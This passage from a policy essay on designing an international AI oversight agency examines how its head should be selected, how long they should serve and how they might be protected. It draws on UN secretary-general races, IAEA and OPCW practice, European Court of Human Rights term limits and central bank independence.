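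Grynspan, a former vice president of Costa Rica who has led the UN's trade and development body, would have enough votes if there were no veto. Her eleven votes exceed both the nine that the Council requires and the ten that would make two-thirds. She also had eleven in the seventh poll on 30 October (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates*, 2026), so her total was the same after another month of voting. Nusseibeh has the fewest permanent members against her but is one vote short. Straw polls are not binding, though, and a member may discourage a candidate it could accept in order to get something in return.

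A former UN diplomat quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Intrigue ratchets up as UN struggles to pick its new leader* said many people believe Washington and Moscow oppose Grynspan. Many observers see Nusseibeh as Washington's likely favourite. Human rights groups object to her because of accusations, which her country denies, that it has backed a paramilitary force in Sudan's civil war.

In a UN Security Council debate in December 2025, Russia and the United States said what sort of secretary-general they want. Russia referred to "the future head of the Secretariat", and the United States described the job mainly as that of "chief administrative officer". The UN Charter uses the second phrase, but it also lets the secretary-general bring any threat to peace before the Council, and many other members want the next one to use that power more. According to Security Council Report, some of them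 worry about how independent a candidate with both Russian and American support could be.

The Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council does not agree by 31 December. In 1961, after Hammarskjöld's death, the Council recommended U Thant as acting secretary-general and the Assembly appointed him. In 1966 the two bodies extended Thant's term by nearly two months while they settled on his second term. Both solutions need agreement in the Council, which the UN lacks now. The Assembly also once extended Trygve Lie's term without the Council, but Moscow called that illegal. In The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026), former UN official Daniel Safran-Hon compares a vacancy to a supertanker whose captain has died. He says the first officer can keep it moving but cannot make senior appointments or do the budget.

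### What a veto selects for

Dag Hammarskjöld is the usual counterexample to the common criticism that the UN's procedure produces weak heads because each of the five permanent members vetoes anyone who might stand up to it. In March 1953 nine of the Security Council's eleven members supported Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, but the Soviet Union vetoed him. The Council then settled on Hammarskjöld, a Swedish official little known outside Scandinavia, whom the great powers took for a careful administrator. Within two years he had flown to Beijing to negotiate for captured American airmen. In 1956 he organised the UN's first large peacekeeping force, and by 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to abolish his office.

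Other secretaries-general also surprised the governments that chose them. Thant angered the Johnson administration over Vietnam, Boutros-Ghali quarrelled with Washington until it vetoed his second term, and Annan called the invasion of Iraq illegal. Kurt Waldheim of Austria and Ban Ki-moon of South Korea fit the critics' claim better. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru, chosen in 1981 because no permanent member objected to him, was quiet but helped to end the war between Iran and Iraq. Nine secretaries-general in 80 years are too few to calculate how much weaker the veto makes them, but the record suggests that governments are bad at predicting what a head will do.

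A veto more clearly favours candidates whose views are little known. Suppose each of five permanent members has a 40% chance of objecting to a candidate with a long public record on disputed questions, and a 10% chance of objecting to a little-known one. If one objection is enough to stop a candidate, the first gets through about 8% of the time and the second about 59%, which makes the little-known candidate more than seven times as likely to succeed. If it takes two objections, the figures are about 34% and 92%, and the little-known candidate is less than three times as likely to succeed. In practice members tend to object to the same people, since a candidate who annoys Washington may also annoy London, and this would narrow the gap.

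Little-known candidates may also be hiding something in their past. Waldheim had concealed his service with the German army in the Balkans during the Second World War, and it became public only after he had left the UN. China vetoed him in 1971 and 1976 but abstained in later ballots both times, which let him through.

The preference for little-known candidates could deprive an AI agency of expertise, because most people who understand frontier models well have worked for a company that makes them, criticised one in public or taken a side on whether to slow development. Unlike a diplomat who had never written about AI, a scientist who had signed an open letter calling for a pause would start with at least one determined opponent.

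### Votes, posts and money

Candidates can also promise jobs in return for support. In December 1996 one permanent member, which diplomats took to be France, kept voting to discourage Kofi Annan's candidacy in several colour-coded polls and then stopped. Security Council Report describes a general understanding that France changed its position after it was promised a senior UN post. Nobody has published proof, but a Frenchman took over UN peacekeeping in 1997, and the next four people to run it were also French. Such a promise gives away part of the new head's power to hire before they start work.

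Regions trade votes as well. John Bolton, who had run the campaign against Bustani and later became American ambassador to the UN, wrote that African and Asian states made a deal in 2001, in which Asia would support a second term for Annan, Africa's third in a row, and Africa would support an Asian candidate in 2006. All but one of the 2006 candidates came from Asia, but the ordinary expectation that regions take turns would explain that equally well. That expectation is weak, since in 2016 most governments thought it was Eastern Europe's turn and the Council chose a Portuguese candidate. Western Europeans have served eight of the seventeen terms so far, and Eastern Europeans none.

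The same question arises for the officials below the head. In *Who runs the international system?* (2019), Paul Novosad and Eric Werker studied the nationalities of the UN secretariat's most senior officials over 60 years. Small, rich democracies, such as the Nordic countries, held the most posts relative to their size. Countries tended to hold more of the senior posts if they were democratic, spent more on diplomacy, or had more economic and military power, and this pattern changed slowly. American influence declined, but the secretariat remained closer to the United States than the world as a whole was. These are correlations, and a country with many diplomats may simply have more qualified applicants.

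The influence of money on the choice of a head is harder to trace. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rises by 59% on average when it takes one of the Security Council's rotating seats. This shows that the United States values votes in the Council, but it does not concern the choice of a secretary-general. In 2019, before China's candidate, Qu Dongyu, was elected head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, China cancelled about $78 million of Cameroon's debt, and Cameroon's candidate then withdrew. Nobody has proved that the two events were connected.

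A secret ballot makes votes harder to buy, because the buyer cannot check how anyone voted. Secrecy depends on small details. In 2006 the Council listed every candidate on one sheet, so the pattern of marks could reveal who had filled it in. In 2016 it used a separate sheet for each candidate and identical pens, and its president shredded the papers after each round. An agency that elects its head by secret ballot would also need to keep phones out of the voting booth, since a voter could photograph the ballot to show the buyer.

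The rules on campaign money for candidates for UN Secretary-General are weak. Under a General Assembly resolution of September 2025, candidates should disclose their sources of funding when nominated, but they need not give amounts, and the disclosure can miss money that arrives later. By April 2026 no candidate had stated in their nomination papers how much they had received. Disclosure need not be difficult. According to *A Focus on Financial Disclosures*, by 1 for 8 Billion, a campaign for a more open selection, Danilo Türk said in 2016 that Slovenia's government was paying for his candidacy, with a limit of 40,000 euros. Senior UN officials already have to file confidential financial statements, so candidates face weaker requirements than the people who would work under them. In the letter that opened the race, the United Nations (2025) asks candidates who hold UN posts only to "consider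 suspending" that work, and Grossi has not suspended his.

Candidates to head an AI agency should publish every contribution, with its amount and date, up to the day of the vote, and take nothing from AI companies. These rules would not catch a promise of a job afterwards, but they would stop the crudest attempts to buy influence.

Public hearings are the reform that has gone furthest. Since 2016, candidates for UN secretary-general have answered questions from member states in livestreamed sessions of the General Assembly. In April 2026 each session lasted three hours. Security Council Report found that the greater openness in 2016 helped the Council assess the candidates. Guterres performed well in that year's hearings, which may have helped him win even though it was not his region's turn.

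But hearings cannot change the position of a government that has already decided. In 2016 Kristalina Georgieva entered the race late and did badly in her only poll. In 2026 Nusseibeh entered on 21 October, six months after the main hearings, and within six weeks had fewer permanent members against her than any other candidate. Some states wanted the Assembly to hold its own straw polls, which would have shown the Council how the other 178 members felt. The permanent members all opposed the idea, partly because a poor result could embarrass the candidate they later chose.

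### Acceptance against independence

Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, doubts that the UN's procedure is rational, but he also says that a messy process may be necessary to get a leader whom the big powers will listen to. His argument applies fairly well to AI. A head whom the United States or China rejected might get no inspectors into that country's laboratories and no money from its government. But if those two governments picked the head, other states might not trust a report that cleared an American or Chinese company.

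Past appointments suggest that initial acceptance by powerful states helps a head less than Gowan's argument implies. None of the five permanent members vetoed Guterres in 2016 or 2021, and critics now say he has lost influence because he fell out with both Washington and Moscow. Members chose Bustani by acclamation twice, and the United States forced him out two years after the second appointment. Washington supported ElBaradei in 1997 and was trying to replace him by 2005. Each time, earlier consent did not protect the head once the powerful state's interests changed or he did something it disliked.

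A state's opposition to a new head can also fade. In 1961 the IAEA's members chose Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish physicist, over fierce objections from the Soviet Union, which wanted somebody from a developing country. Soviet officials were hostile to him at first, but within a few years they had come to want nuclear inspections, especially in West Germany, and they worked with him until he retired in 1981. A state that wants the agency's work done will probably tolerate a head it voted against.

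There is a real risk that a hand-picked head will obey the government that chose them, but it is easy to exaggerate. Annan was Washington's choice and Amano had its support, yet both contradicted it on important matters. At the World Bank, the effect of a president's loyalty is hard to separate from that of American voting power, because every president has been American. Even so, a head known to have been installed by one government starts at a disadvantage that may take years of good conduct to overcome.

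A selection rule should give the strongest states enough say that they will work with the head, but give none of them reason to think the post is theirs.

### A supermajority without a single veto

One such rule would copy the IAEA's two-thirds vote and add a better way out of deadlock. Suppose an AI agency has a board of 35 states, of which 12 usually vote with the United States, nine with China, and 14 with neither. If all 35 vote, a candidate needs 24 votes, so one backed by the American group and the unaligned members would win with 26, while one backed by the Chinese group and the unaligned members would fail with 23. Both governments would have influence, but the United States could block a candidate only if all 11 of its partners voted with it, and it failed to hold its partners together against ElBaradei in 2005. China would need three votes beyond its usual nine.

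This is still lopsided, because only the larger group can block alone. An agency could reduce the imbalance by how it allocates board seats, but no voting rule removes it altogether.

It is difficult to decide what should happen when nobody gets 24 votes. The simplest fallback is to lower the threshold after a few rounds, as the WHO does, but then the 24-vote requirement would no longer force anyone to compromise. If the threshold dropped to 22 after the third round, the 23 members who support the Chinese group's candidate would only have to wait. Everyone can foresee this, so the threshold would effectively be 22 from the start.

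A better fallback would make every group that has a favourite lose something by waiting. For example, after five failed rounds, all the candidates would have to withdraw and nominations would reopen. Something like this happened at the UN in 1981. After 16 inconclusive ballots, the Security Council's president, Olara Otunnu of Uganda, persuaded both leading candidates to step aside. He then gave the permanent members a list of nine new names and asked which they would discourage, and the Council agreed on Pérez de Cuéllar less than four weeks after the last failed ballot. With a written rule, the process wouldn't depend on someone persuading the candidates to withdraw. If the second field also failed, all the member states could choose between its two leading candidates by simple majority. A group that expected to win that vote could still stall, but it would lose its first favourite and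 several months.

Dropping candidates puts no pressure on a government that would be happy with no head, so the statute needs to fill a vacancy automatically. 1 for 8 Billion's *New report explains contingency for a Secretary-General leaving office early* recommends that the UN's deputy secretary-general take over immediately while a full selection is held. In an AI agency, the deputy should take over with every power of the office, including ordering inspections and issuing warnings, so that a state under investigation gains nothing from delay. The deputy should also be barred from standing for the post, because an acting head who is a candidate, as Feruta was in 2019, has a reason to please the voters.

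The most serious objection is that the United States and China would not join a body whose head they could not veto. Both have joined such a body before, the IAEA, but that is weak evidence because the agency mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The chemical weapons watchdog is a closer parallel, because the United States and Russia let it inspect their own stockpiles without having a veto over its director-general. But when the United States wanted to remove Bustani as director-general, it threatened to withhold its money, so a large contributor without a formal veto still has other ways to get what it wants. For AI, the objection may be correct, since neither government signed even September's call to explore an institution.

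If it is correct, the founders could give each of the few states whose companies train the largest models the right to strike one candidate per selection, instead of a veto. Parties to commercial arbitration often choose an arbitrator similarly, with each side striking names it cannot accept from a list. With three such states and six candidates, at least three candidates would remain. In the UN race, all eight candidates faced a possible veto after the poll of 20 November, as Arete News reported. One strike for each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could have removed at most five of them.

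A strike would let a state block the one candidate it feared most, though the agency would probably still lose some outspoken experts. A strike would satisfy a government that wanted to avoid an enemy, but not one that wanted to approve the head. The agency could also publish the strikes so that people could see which government had refused whom, which the UN's red ballots do not show.

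## How long should the head serve?

A government that can block a candidate can usually also block a sitting head's reappointment when the term ends. The length of the term and the rule on renewal therefore determine how often a head has to win the members' support again, and how much of the work the head does with reappointment in mind.

### The rules in six organisations

| Organisation | Term | Renewal | Where the rule is |
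|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Five years | Once, by custom | A 1946 resolution of the General Assembly |
| IAEA | Four years | No limit | Its statute |
| OPCW | Four years | Once | The chemical weapons treaty |
| World Health Organization | Five years | Once | The Assembly's rules of procedure |
| International Seabed Authority | Four years | No limit | The law of the sea treaty |
| European Central Bank, executive board | Eight years | None | The EU treaty |

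The UN Charter sets no term for the secretary-general. A 1946 resolution gave the first one five years, with the option of five more, and left the Security Council and the General Assembly free to change this later. Nobody has served three terms. Kurt Waldheim sought a third in 1981, but China repeatedly vetoed him. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does not allow its director-general a third term. OPCW's *Renewal of the Appointment of the Director-General* (2021), which gave Fernando Arias his second term, quotes the rule that the term is four years, "renewable for one further term, but not thereafter".

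The IAEA's statute does not limit how many times its head can be reappointed. By Rauf's count, Sigvard Eklund served five terms and Hans Blix four, so two Swedes ran the agency for 36 years. In 2012 the UN's Joint Inspection Unit recommended a limit of two successive terms, partly so that regions could take turns and new heads could bring new ideas.

Some members had already tried to set a limit in 2009, while they were choosing ElBaradei's successor. In *cable 09UNVIEVIENNA94* (2009), published by WikiLeaks, American diplomats described that March's Board meeting and wrote that Russia had surprised them by opposing the limit. Officials in Moscow thought it would look like criticism of earlier directors general. Developing countries meanwhile tied the question to their share of senior posts, and the idea lapsed. A limit is much easier to adopt before the first head takes office, when nobody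 can interpret it as criticism of a particular person.

### What a second term is worth

Suppose a head values a second term at 10 points and has an 80% chance of getting it. Her inspectors discover that a government with a veto over her reappointment helped a company hide a dangerous test result. If she names the government in her report, her chance falls to 30%, and the expected value of a second term falls by 5 points, from 8 to 3.

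If the head values an honest report at 3 points, she will leave the name out. With a single term, she loses no points by including it, so she will.

However, the same government may be able to offer or block her next job. Suppose she hopes for a post worth 6 points, and the government can cut her chance of getting it from 50% to 10%. She then expects to lose 2.4 points by naming the government, which is still less than 3, so she names it. If the post is worth 10 points, she expects to lose 4 and leaves the name out again. A single term therefore reduces the pressure on a head, but how much depends on what heads want to do afterwards.

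How much the head loses by being honest also depends on how members choose her. On a 35-member board that decides by a two-thirds majority, a government she offends controls only its own vote and those of the partners it can persuade. If naming that government lowers her chance of reappointment from 80% to 70%, she loses 1 point, which is small enough for her to accept.

The strike has the opposite effect. If a state could strike a sitting head from the list, naming that state would reduce her chance of a second term to zero, and she would lose 8. An agency that gives a few powerful states a strike should therefore either limit its head to a single term or forbid those states to strike the incumbent.

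A two-term limit removes the pressure to win reappointment only in the second term. If a head on four-year terms has an 80% chance of renewal, she will serve 7.2 years on average and face that pressure for the first four. Without a limit, as at the IAEA, she faces it until she decides to leave.

### Judges who could no longer be re-elected

Too few heads of international organisations have worked under different term rules for anyone to measure this incentive among them. The best evidence comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against governments and has one judge for each member state. Each government nominates three candidates for its seat, a parliamentary assembly elects one, and that judge normally sits in cases against the nominating state. Until 2010 judges served six years and could stand again, but a government could leave a judge off its next list.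 Judges who wanted another term therefore had to rule on complaints against the government that would decide whether to renominate them.

Protocol 14, an amendment to the human rights treaty, replaced this with a single nine-year term in June 2010. The change was meant to reinforce the judges' independence and impartiality, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to Protocol No. 14* (2004). The protocol also ended the practice of electing a replacement judge only for the rest of a predecessor's term, which had sometimes been very short.

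Erik Voeten, a political scientist, studied the judges' votes under the old rules and reported in 2008 that judges were less likely than their colleagues to find a violation by the state that had nominated them. He found no sign that they otherwise voted along geopolitical lines, but some evidence that judges with insecure careers favoured their own governments more. His study could not fully separate two explanations. Judges might side with their governments to keep their jobs, or governments might nominate people who already agreed with them.

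Protocol 14 ended re-election for judges on the European Court of Human Rights, including those already serving. Governments had chosen the serving judges under the old rules, so a change in their votes could not come from a change in the kind of person nominated. In *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*, Øyvind Stiansen found that these judges became significantly less likely to side with their own states after they lost the chance of re-election. The timing also supports his case, because the judges had no control over when the rule would change. The protocol needed every member's ratification, and Russia held it up for years before ratifying in early 2010.

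Protocol 14 also lengthened the terms of sitting judges, to nine years in total for those in their first term and by two years for the rest. This is an important weakness in the comparison, because a judge with more time left has less reason to worry about the next job, so part of the effect may be due to the extra years. It hardly matters for designing a single term, though, because a sensible one would be long anyway.

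*Judicial independence and impartiality* (Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy, 2023) looked at what the judges wrote as well as how they voted. After the change, judges wrote more separate opinions, more of these criticised the state that had appointed the judge, and fewer defended it. Judges on single terms were also more likely to treat a violation as part of a wider problem and to advise their governments on how to fix it. This is weaker evidence that the change caused the difference, because it includes judges whom governments chose after 2010. But it suggests that the judges used their freedom to do the job more thoroughly.

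### Independence, accountability and transparency

Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argued in 2017 that the designers of an international court can fully achieve only two of independence, accountability and transparency. By accountability they mainly meant that governments can refuse to reappoint a judge, and by transparency that outsiders can see how each judge voted. If governments can see the votes and control reappointment, judges have good reason to please them. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg publishes its judges' votes and no longer allows them to be reappointed. The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg has kept renewable six-year terms and keeps the votes secret.

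*Shaping the Bench*, a study of every possible reappointment to the Luxembourg court, found that secrecy did not fully protect its judges, as governments still dropped some of them for their ideology. But most judges kept their seats, because governments also wanted someone with influence inside the court, and the judges elect colleagues to some of its most influential positions. The study concludes that this undermines the common belief that renewable terms weaken independence.

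That conclusion is a little too strong. Judges would also be reappointed at a high rate if they took care not to offend the governments that could drop them, just as dismissals can be rare even when threats of dismissal are frequent. The useful finding is that governments give weight to good work when they can learn about it from people who see it firsthand.

Secrecy also failed to protect judges at the WTO. Its Appellate Body issued rulings without saying which judge had written them, yet in 2016 the United States refused to reappoint Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, citing rulings in cases he had heard. The head of an agency can hardly make decisions anonymously, because the director-general signs the reports and everybody knows who decided to publish them. If Dunoff and Pollack are right, an agency that wants its head to speak openly has to choose between the head's independence and control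 through reappointment.

### Why a director-general is not a judge

The Strasbourg results probably show which way a single term would push a head, but not how far. A judge who rules against the home government needs little from it until the term ends, whereas a director-general who names a government may need its money, data and visas for inspectors the following week. Larsson, Squatrito and colleagues (2022), in *Selection and Appointment in International Adjudication*, note that states that cannot influence a court through appointments may instead cut its funds or threaten to ignore its rulings. An agency is more exposed to both, so a ban on reappointment would remove a smaller share of the pressure on its head than on a judge.

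Each Strasbourg judge also depended on a single government, whereas most heads need the support of a broad coalition, which dilutes any one state's influence unless that state has a veto. Favouritism is easier to measure in judges, because their votes can be compared with those of colleagues from other countries in the same case. A head who accommodates a government by not ordering an inspection leaves no such record.

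A bad appointment also does more harm at an agency than at a court, because an agency has only one head. A court replaces a few of its judges at a time, and the others can outvote a bad one.

### What a single term gives up

Larsson and colleagues reviewed 24 international courts and found that 16 expressly allow reappointment, so most founders have thought it worth the risk. One reason to allow it is that it rewards good work. Suppose that running the agency well raises a head's chance of a second term from 60% to 80%. By the earlier figures, that increase is worth 2 points to her, and she would get none of them if heads could serve only one term.

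There is good evidence that the chance of another term affects how officials behave. In Brazil, mayors may serve two consecutive terms, and the federal government audits towns chosen by lottery. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found in 2011 that mayors who could stand again misappropriated 27% less money than those who could not. But the voters who re-elect a mayor are also the people the theft hurts. A state with a veto over a director-general's reappointment may not mind waste much, but it minds an accurate report about itself a great deal.

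Renewable terms also let members replace a poor head without dismissing anyone. Suppose a quarter of heads turn out to be poor. If members give only the good ones a second four-year term, poor heads will be in charge a seventh of the time, compared with a quarter of the time if every head serves a single term.

This advantage is smaller in practice, because members seldom use renewal to remove poor heads. The IAEA's Board has reappointed every director general since 1961 who asked for another term. The UN has turned down only one secretary-general outright after a single term, Boutros-Ghali, and it did so because the United States opposed him. If members never turn anyone down for poor work, the figure under renewable terms is also one year in four.

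Governments could keep some of the benefit of renewal, without the threat of refusing it, by formally appraising the head's work. Rauf supports having a committee of members from every region appraise the IAEA director general's management, leadership and teamwork. This would also work with a single term, provided the appraisal excluded findings on whether states had kept their agreements. A published appraisal would still affect the head's reputation, which most people in these jobs care about.

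Larsson and colleagues list further possible drawbacks. An organisation loses experienced people, permanent officials may gain influence at the expense of those who come and go, and good candidates may not give up a career for a job they cannot keep. They know of no research that has tested any of these. A long term addresses most of them. In 2006 the West African regional court replaced renewable five-year terms with single four-year terms, possibly so that more countries could have a judge. Copying it would be a mistake, because a head with only four years would be looking for the next job by the third.

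A weak final year is a real drawback of a single seven-year term, but two four-year terms have it too, because members can wait out any head who is about to leave. They can do this with Guterres, who called for an AI framework with five weeks left in office. A head with two terms also spends part of the fourth year campaigning for the second.

### Seven years at the United Nations

The best-known proposal for a single term came in 1990 from Brian Urquhart, who had worked for the UN since its founding, and his colleague Erskine Childers. They proposed that the UN secretary-general serve one seven-year term, to free the office from the politics of re-election and give its holder enough time to carry out a plan. The campaign now called 1 for 8 Billion later adopted the idea. The General Assembly has mentioned a single term as an option in resolutions since 1997 but has never adopted it.

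Limiting the UN Secretary-General to a single seven-year term would not require amending the Charter. The obstacle is that the five permanent members of the Security Council would give up the power to refuse a second term, and each would have to accept the choice for all seven years, even though it might regret it after two.

Under a single seven-year term, Boutros-Ghali would have stayed as UN secretary-general until the end of 1998 instead of 1996, and Washington could not have used its veto to remove him. But Congress was already withholding money from the UN, and he might have spent two more years short of funds. Kofi Annan would have left at the end of 2003, nine months before he called the invasion of Iraq illegal. Dag Hammarskjöld would have left in April 1960, three months before the UN operation in the Congo began. Annan and Hammarskjöld both took those risks in a second term. This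 fits the model, in which a head is freer after reappointment, but a single term would have removed both men before they took them.

Limiting the head to a single term is most valuable where one state can block renewal, as at the UN. An agency loses less by allowing a second term if blocking it takes a third of the board.

A fixed term can also fail if governments reach a private understanding about it. When EU leaders chose Wim Duisenberg of the Netherlands as the European Central Bank's first president in 1998, France wanted its own candidate, Jean-Claude Trichet. Duisenberg announced that, because of his age, he did not intend to serve his full eight years. He left in 2003 and Trichet replaced him.

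### The third term at the test ban organisation

In 2021, a dispute arose at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna because its term limit was a custom that the incumbent did not accept. The organization runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Its treaty allows the head two four-year terms, in the same words as the chemical weapons treaty. But the test ban treaty has never entered into force, because several states, including the United States, have not ratified it. A provisional body therefore does the work, and the treaty's limit did not formally apply to its head.

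Lassina Zerbo, a geophysicist from Burkina Faso, was due to finish his second term as executive secretary in July 2021. Australia nominated Robert Floyd, the head of its nuclear safeguards office, to succeed him, and Zerbo let members know he was willing to stay for a third term. His supporters could point to his experience and to the pandemic, which made a handover harder. His opponents thought two terms were enough. The members also argued over whether states that were behind with their dues could vote. The contest began in 2020 and did not end until May 2021, when Floyd won the necessary two-thirds majority.

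The members got a new head on time, so the harm was limited to months of quarrelling. But an AI agency could easily end up with the same gap in its rules. If governments agreed on a treaty, a provisional secretariat would probably start work before enough of them had ratified it. That stage can last for decades, and the test ban body has been provisional since 1996. Any limit on the head's term should therefore apply from the provisional body's first day.

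### The next job

In December 2021, just over four months after his term in Vienna ended, Zerbo became prime minister of Burkina Faso. Nothing suggests that he had favoured his country while in office. But governments often have such posts to give, and Larsson and colleagues note that a judge's home state can be crucial to the next international or national appointment. Stiansen also warned that states could reward loyal judges with other prestigious offices. He still found that ending re-election had an effect, so the hope of a later job cannot have fully replaced the hope of re-election. But the judges he studied had to retire at 70, so many of them probably had little career left after the Court, whereas a younger director-general would have more to gain from a later job.

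The 1946 UN resolution that set the secretary-general's term also said that members should not offer a secretary-general, at least immediately after retirement, a government post in which confidential information might embarrass other members. It said the secretary-general should refuse such a post, but it set no fixed period for the restriction and no penalty for breaking it. Ban Ki-moon went home to South Korea in January 2017, less than two weeks after leaving the UN, and began exploring a run for president. Critics cited the resolution, but he gave up within weeks, mainly for domestic political reasons.

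A fixed period is clearer but easy to wait out. José Manuel Barroso, a former president of the European Commission, needed its approval for new jobs for 18 months after leaving office. He joined the investment bank Goldman Sachs in July 2016, about two months after that period ended. After an outcry over the move, the Commission lengthened the period to two years for its members and three for its president.

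In the model, a delay helps even though it does not permanently forbid anything. The head hoped for a post worth 10 points and left the government's name out of her report because she would have lost 4 points by including it. If she has to wait three years and the post is then worth only 5 points to her, she would lose only 2 by naming the government, so she includes the name. By then, the government may also have changed, or its officials may have forgotten what they owed her.

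An AI agency's limits on the head's next job should obviously cover the companies that train frontier models, along with their investors and chip suppliers. Government jobs are harder to restrict, because no agency can stop a citizen from standing for election at home. The agency could still bar the former head from appointed posts in any state it inspects, including his or her own, for two or three years. Few good candidates would accept that without an income, least of all AI researchers who could earn far more in industry. The agency should therefore keep paying the former head's salary during the waiting period, and stop if he or she takes a forbidden job.

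## Which rules protect the mandate without putting the head beyond control?

A single long term protects a head only if members cannot easily dismiss the head early, cut off the agency's funding or punish the head personally. Some rules protect the head, for example by forbidding dismissal without proof of misconduct. Others protect the mandate by settling in advance what the agency will inspect, what it must report and how much money it gets, whoever is in charge.

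Rules that protect the mandate make the choice of head matter less. Suppose an AI agency carries out 100 inspections a year in two rival states, A and B. If the head chooses every site, A might get 30 inspections under a head who leans towards it and 70 under one who leans towards B, so 40 inspections depend on who gets the job. If fixed rules instead assign 40 inspections to each state and the head divides the other 20 in the same proportions, A gets 46 under the first head and 54 under the second, a difference of 8.

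Rules that protect the head, rather than the mandate, raise the stakes of the appointment. If members cannot dismiss a head during a seven-year term, the difference between one head and another adds up to 280 inspections when the head chooses every site, but only 56 when fixed rules assign most of them. Strongly protecting the head while leaving the task to the head's judgment therefore makes a worse fight over the appointment more likely.

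### Removal for cause

Under a rule of removal for cause, members can dismiss a head only on stated grounds and by a stated procedure. This guards against dismissals like Bustani's, for "lack of confidence". The European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016) contains one of the strictest versions. Only the EU's Court of Justice can retire a member of the European Central Bank's executive board early, and only if the member no longer meets the conditions for the job or has committed serious misconduct. Only the bank's governing bodies can ask the Court to act, so no government can start the process. National authorities can dismiss the governor of a national central bank, but only on the same two grounds, and the governor can challenge the decision in the same Court.

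The first test came in February 2018, when Latvia's anti-corruption office barred the central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from doing his job while it investigated him for bribery. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019) explains that the judges treated even a temporary ban as a removal. They accepted that a suspension may be necessary to stop a governor from obstructing an investigation, but required "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct. Latvia gave them no evidence, even after the Court's president asked for documents, so they annulled the ban.

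In December 2023 a Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs in a bribery case and sentenced him to six years in prison, according to The Baltic Times' *First instance court slaps real jail term on former central bank president* (2023). He denied guilt and could still appeal. The European judges had not cleared him, and without a requirement to show evidence, a government could suspend any governor it disliked. But their ruling restored the right to run a central bank to a man whom another court later convicted.

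An AI agency could reduce that drawback by allowing an immediate suspension on full pay, which would lapse unless the accusers gave a court their evidence within, say, 30 days. Under this rule, Latvia would have had a strong reason to hand over its file.

The other ground for removal, no longer meeting the conditions for the job, is easier to stretch, because somebody has to write the conditions. *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou* (2026), written by an adviser to the EU's Court, describes a Bulgarian case in which an anti-corruption commission objected that a deputy governor of the central bank had held shares in a company and sat on the boards of a research institute and a golf club. In July 2024 he sent the bank his defence and asked for a hearing with his lawyer present. The bank's council found grounds to dismiss him the same day. The objections may well have been sound, but a government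 that wanted to remove someone could write a condition that only that person failed. A statute for an AI agency should therefore list the conditions and let members apply new ones only to future heads.

### Does the written rule do anything?

Central banks offer the largest body of evidence on whether legal protection works. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored central bank laws in 72 countries over four decades, including the rules on dismissing the governor. It also counted how often each bank changed its governor, which reflects what governments did regardless of the law. Argentina's governors, for example, lasted about a year on average. In industrial countries, banks with more legal independence had lower inflation. In developing countries, the law made no visible difference, but frequent changes of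 governor went with higher inflation.

Later work weakened the second finding. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) used a larger dataset on governors that also covered the 1990s. After it controlled for other influences on inflation, turnover was often no longer significant, and where it was, the result depended on including countries with very high inflation. In those countries, inflation could cause the dismissals, because governments may look for somebody to blame. Low turnover is also ambiguous, because a governor may keep the job by always obeying the finance minister.

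Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2008 that laws granting central banks independence lowered inflation most where governments faced moderate political checks. Policy was already reasonable where checks were strong, and governments ignored the law where checks were very weak. Zimbabwe strengthened its central bank's legal independence in 1995 and had one of history's worst hyperinflations a little over a decade later.

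The other members are the nearest thing an international agency has to a political check. A clause against arbitrary dismissal probably does little unless enough of them would object to a breach, and only seven voted to keep Bustani. A tribunal later ruled in his favour and could award him money, but this was after he had lost the job.

### Immunity

A government can also arrest, prosecute or sue a head. The standard protection is the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which gives the secretary-general the same immunity as a diplomat. The convention grants officials immunity in the interests of the UN and "not for the personal benefit of the individuals themselves". The secretary-general has a duty to waive an official's immunity when it would obstruct justice and a waiver would not harm the UN, and the Security Council can waive the secretary-general's.

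The IMF's rules are narrower, covering only official acts. In 2012 a New York judge rejected Dominique Strauss-Kahn's claim that immunity protected him from a lawsuit by the hotel worker who had accused him of sexual assault. An AI agency should copy the narrower rule, and its board should decide whether to waive the head's immunity by a majority that no single state can block.

Immunity from courts does not stop a government from imposing sanctions. The EU's blocking statute, a 1996 law, forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. The EU extended it to sanctions on Iran in 2018, but large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more. Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the International Criminal Court (ICC), complained in September that no member state had committed to challenging the sanctions on ICC officials before the UN's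 court. An agency can protect itself better through practical steps such as keeping accounts with several central banks and not depending on one country's software.

### A prosecutor accused of misconduct

The International Criminal Court had to judge a powerful official under rules that it was still writing. In 2024 the court's internal watchdog received allegations that Karim Khan, then the chief prosecutor, had sexually harassed a woman on his staff, which he denies. The watchdog closed the matter because she had not made a formal complaint. Laucci argues that it could have investigated without one. But investigating against an alleged victim's wishes could have harmed her, so the decision was not obviously wrong.

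That November the president of the Assembly of States Parties, the body of all the member states, called in outside investigators from the UN's oversight office. Khan stayed in charge until May 2025, although his accuser had worked for him. The Assembly's *Statement by the ASP Presidency* (2025) confirmed only in June that a panel of judicial experts would assess the investigators' report. In October, Opinio Juris' *Failing the Institution* (2025) noted that nearly a year had passed without a published result.

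The investigators submitted 150 pages in December. According to media reports cited by the American Branch of the International Law Association (ABILA, 2026), they concluded that there had been "non-consensual sexual contact". Khan's lawyer disputes that they reached a conclusive finding. On 9 March 2026, three judges unanimously decided that the investigators' findings did not establish misconduct.

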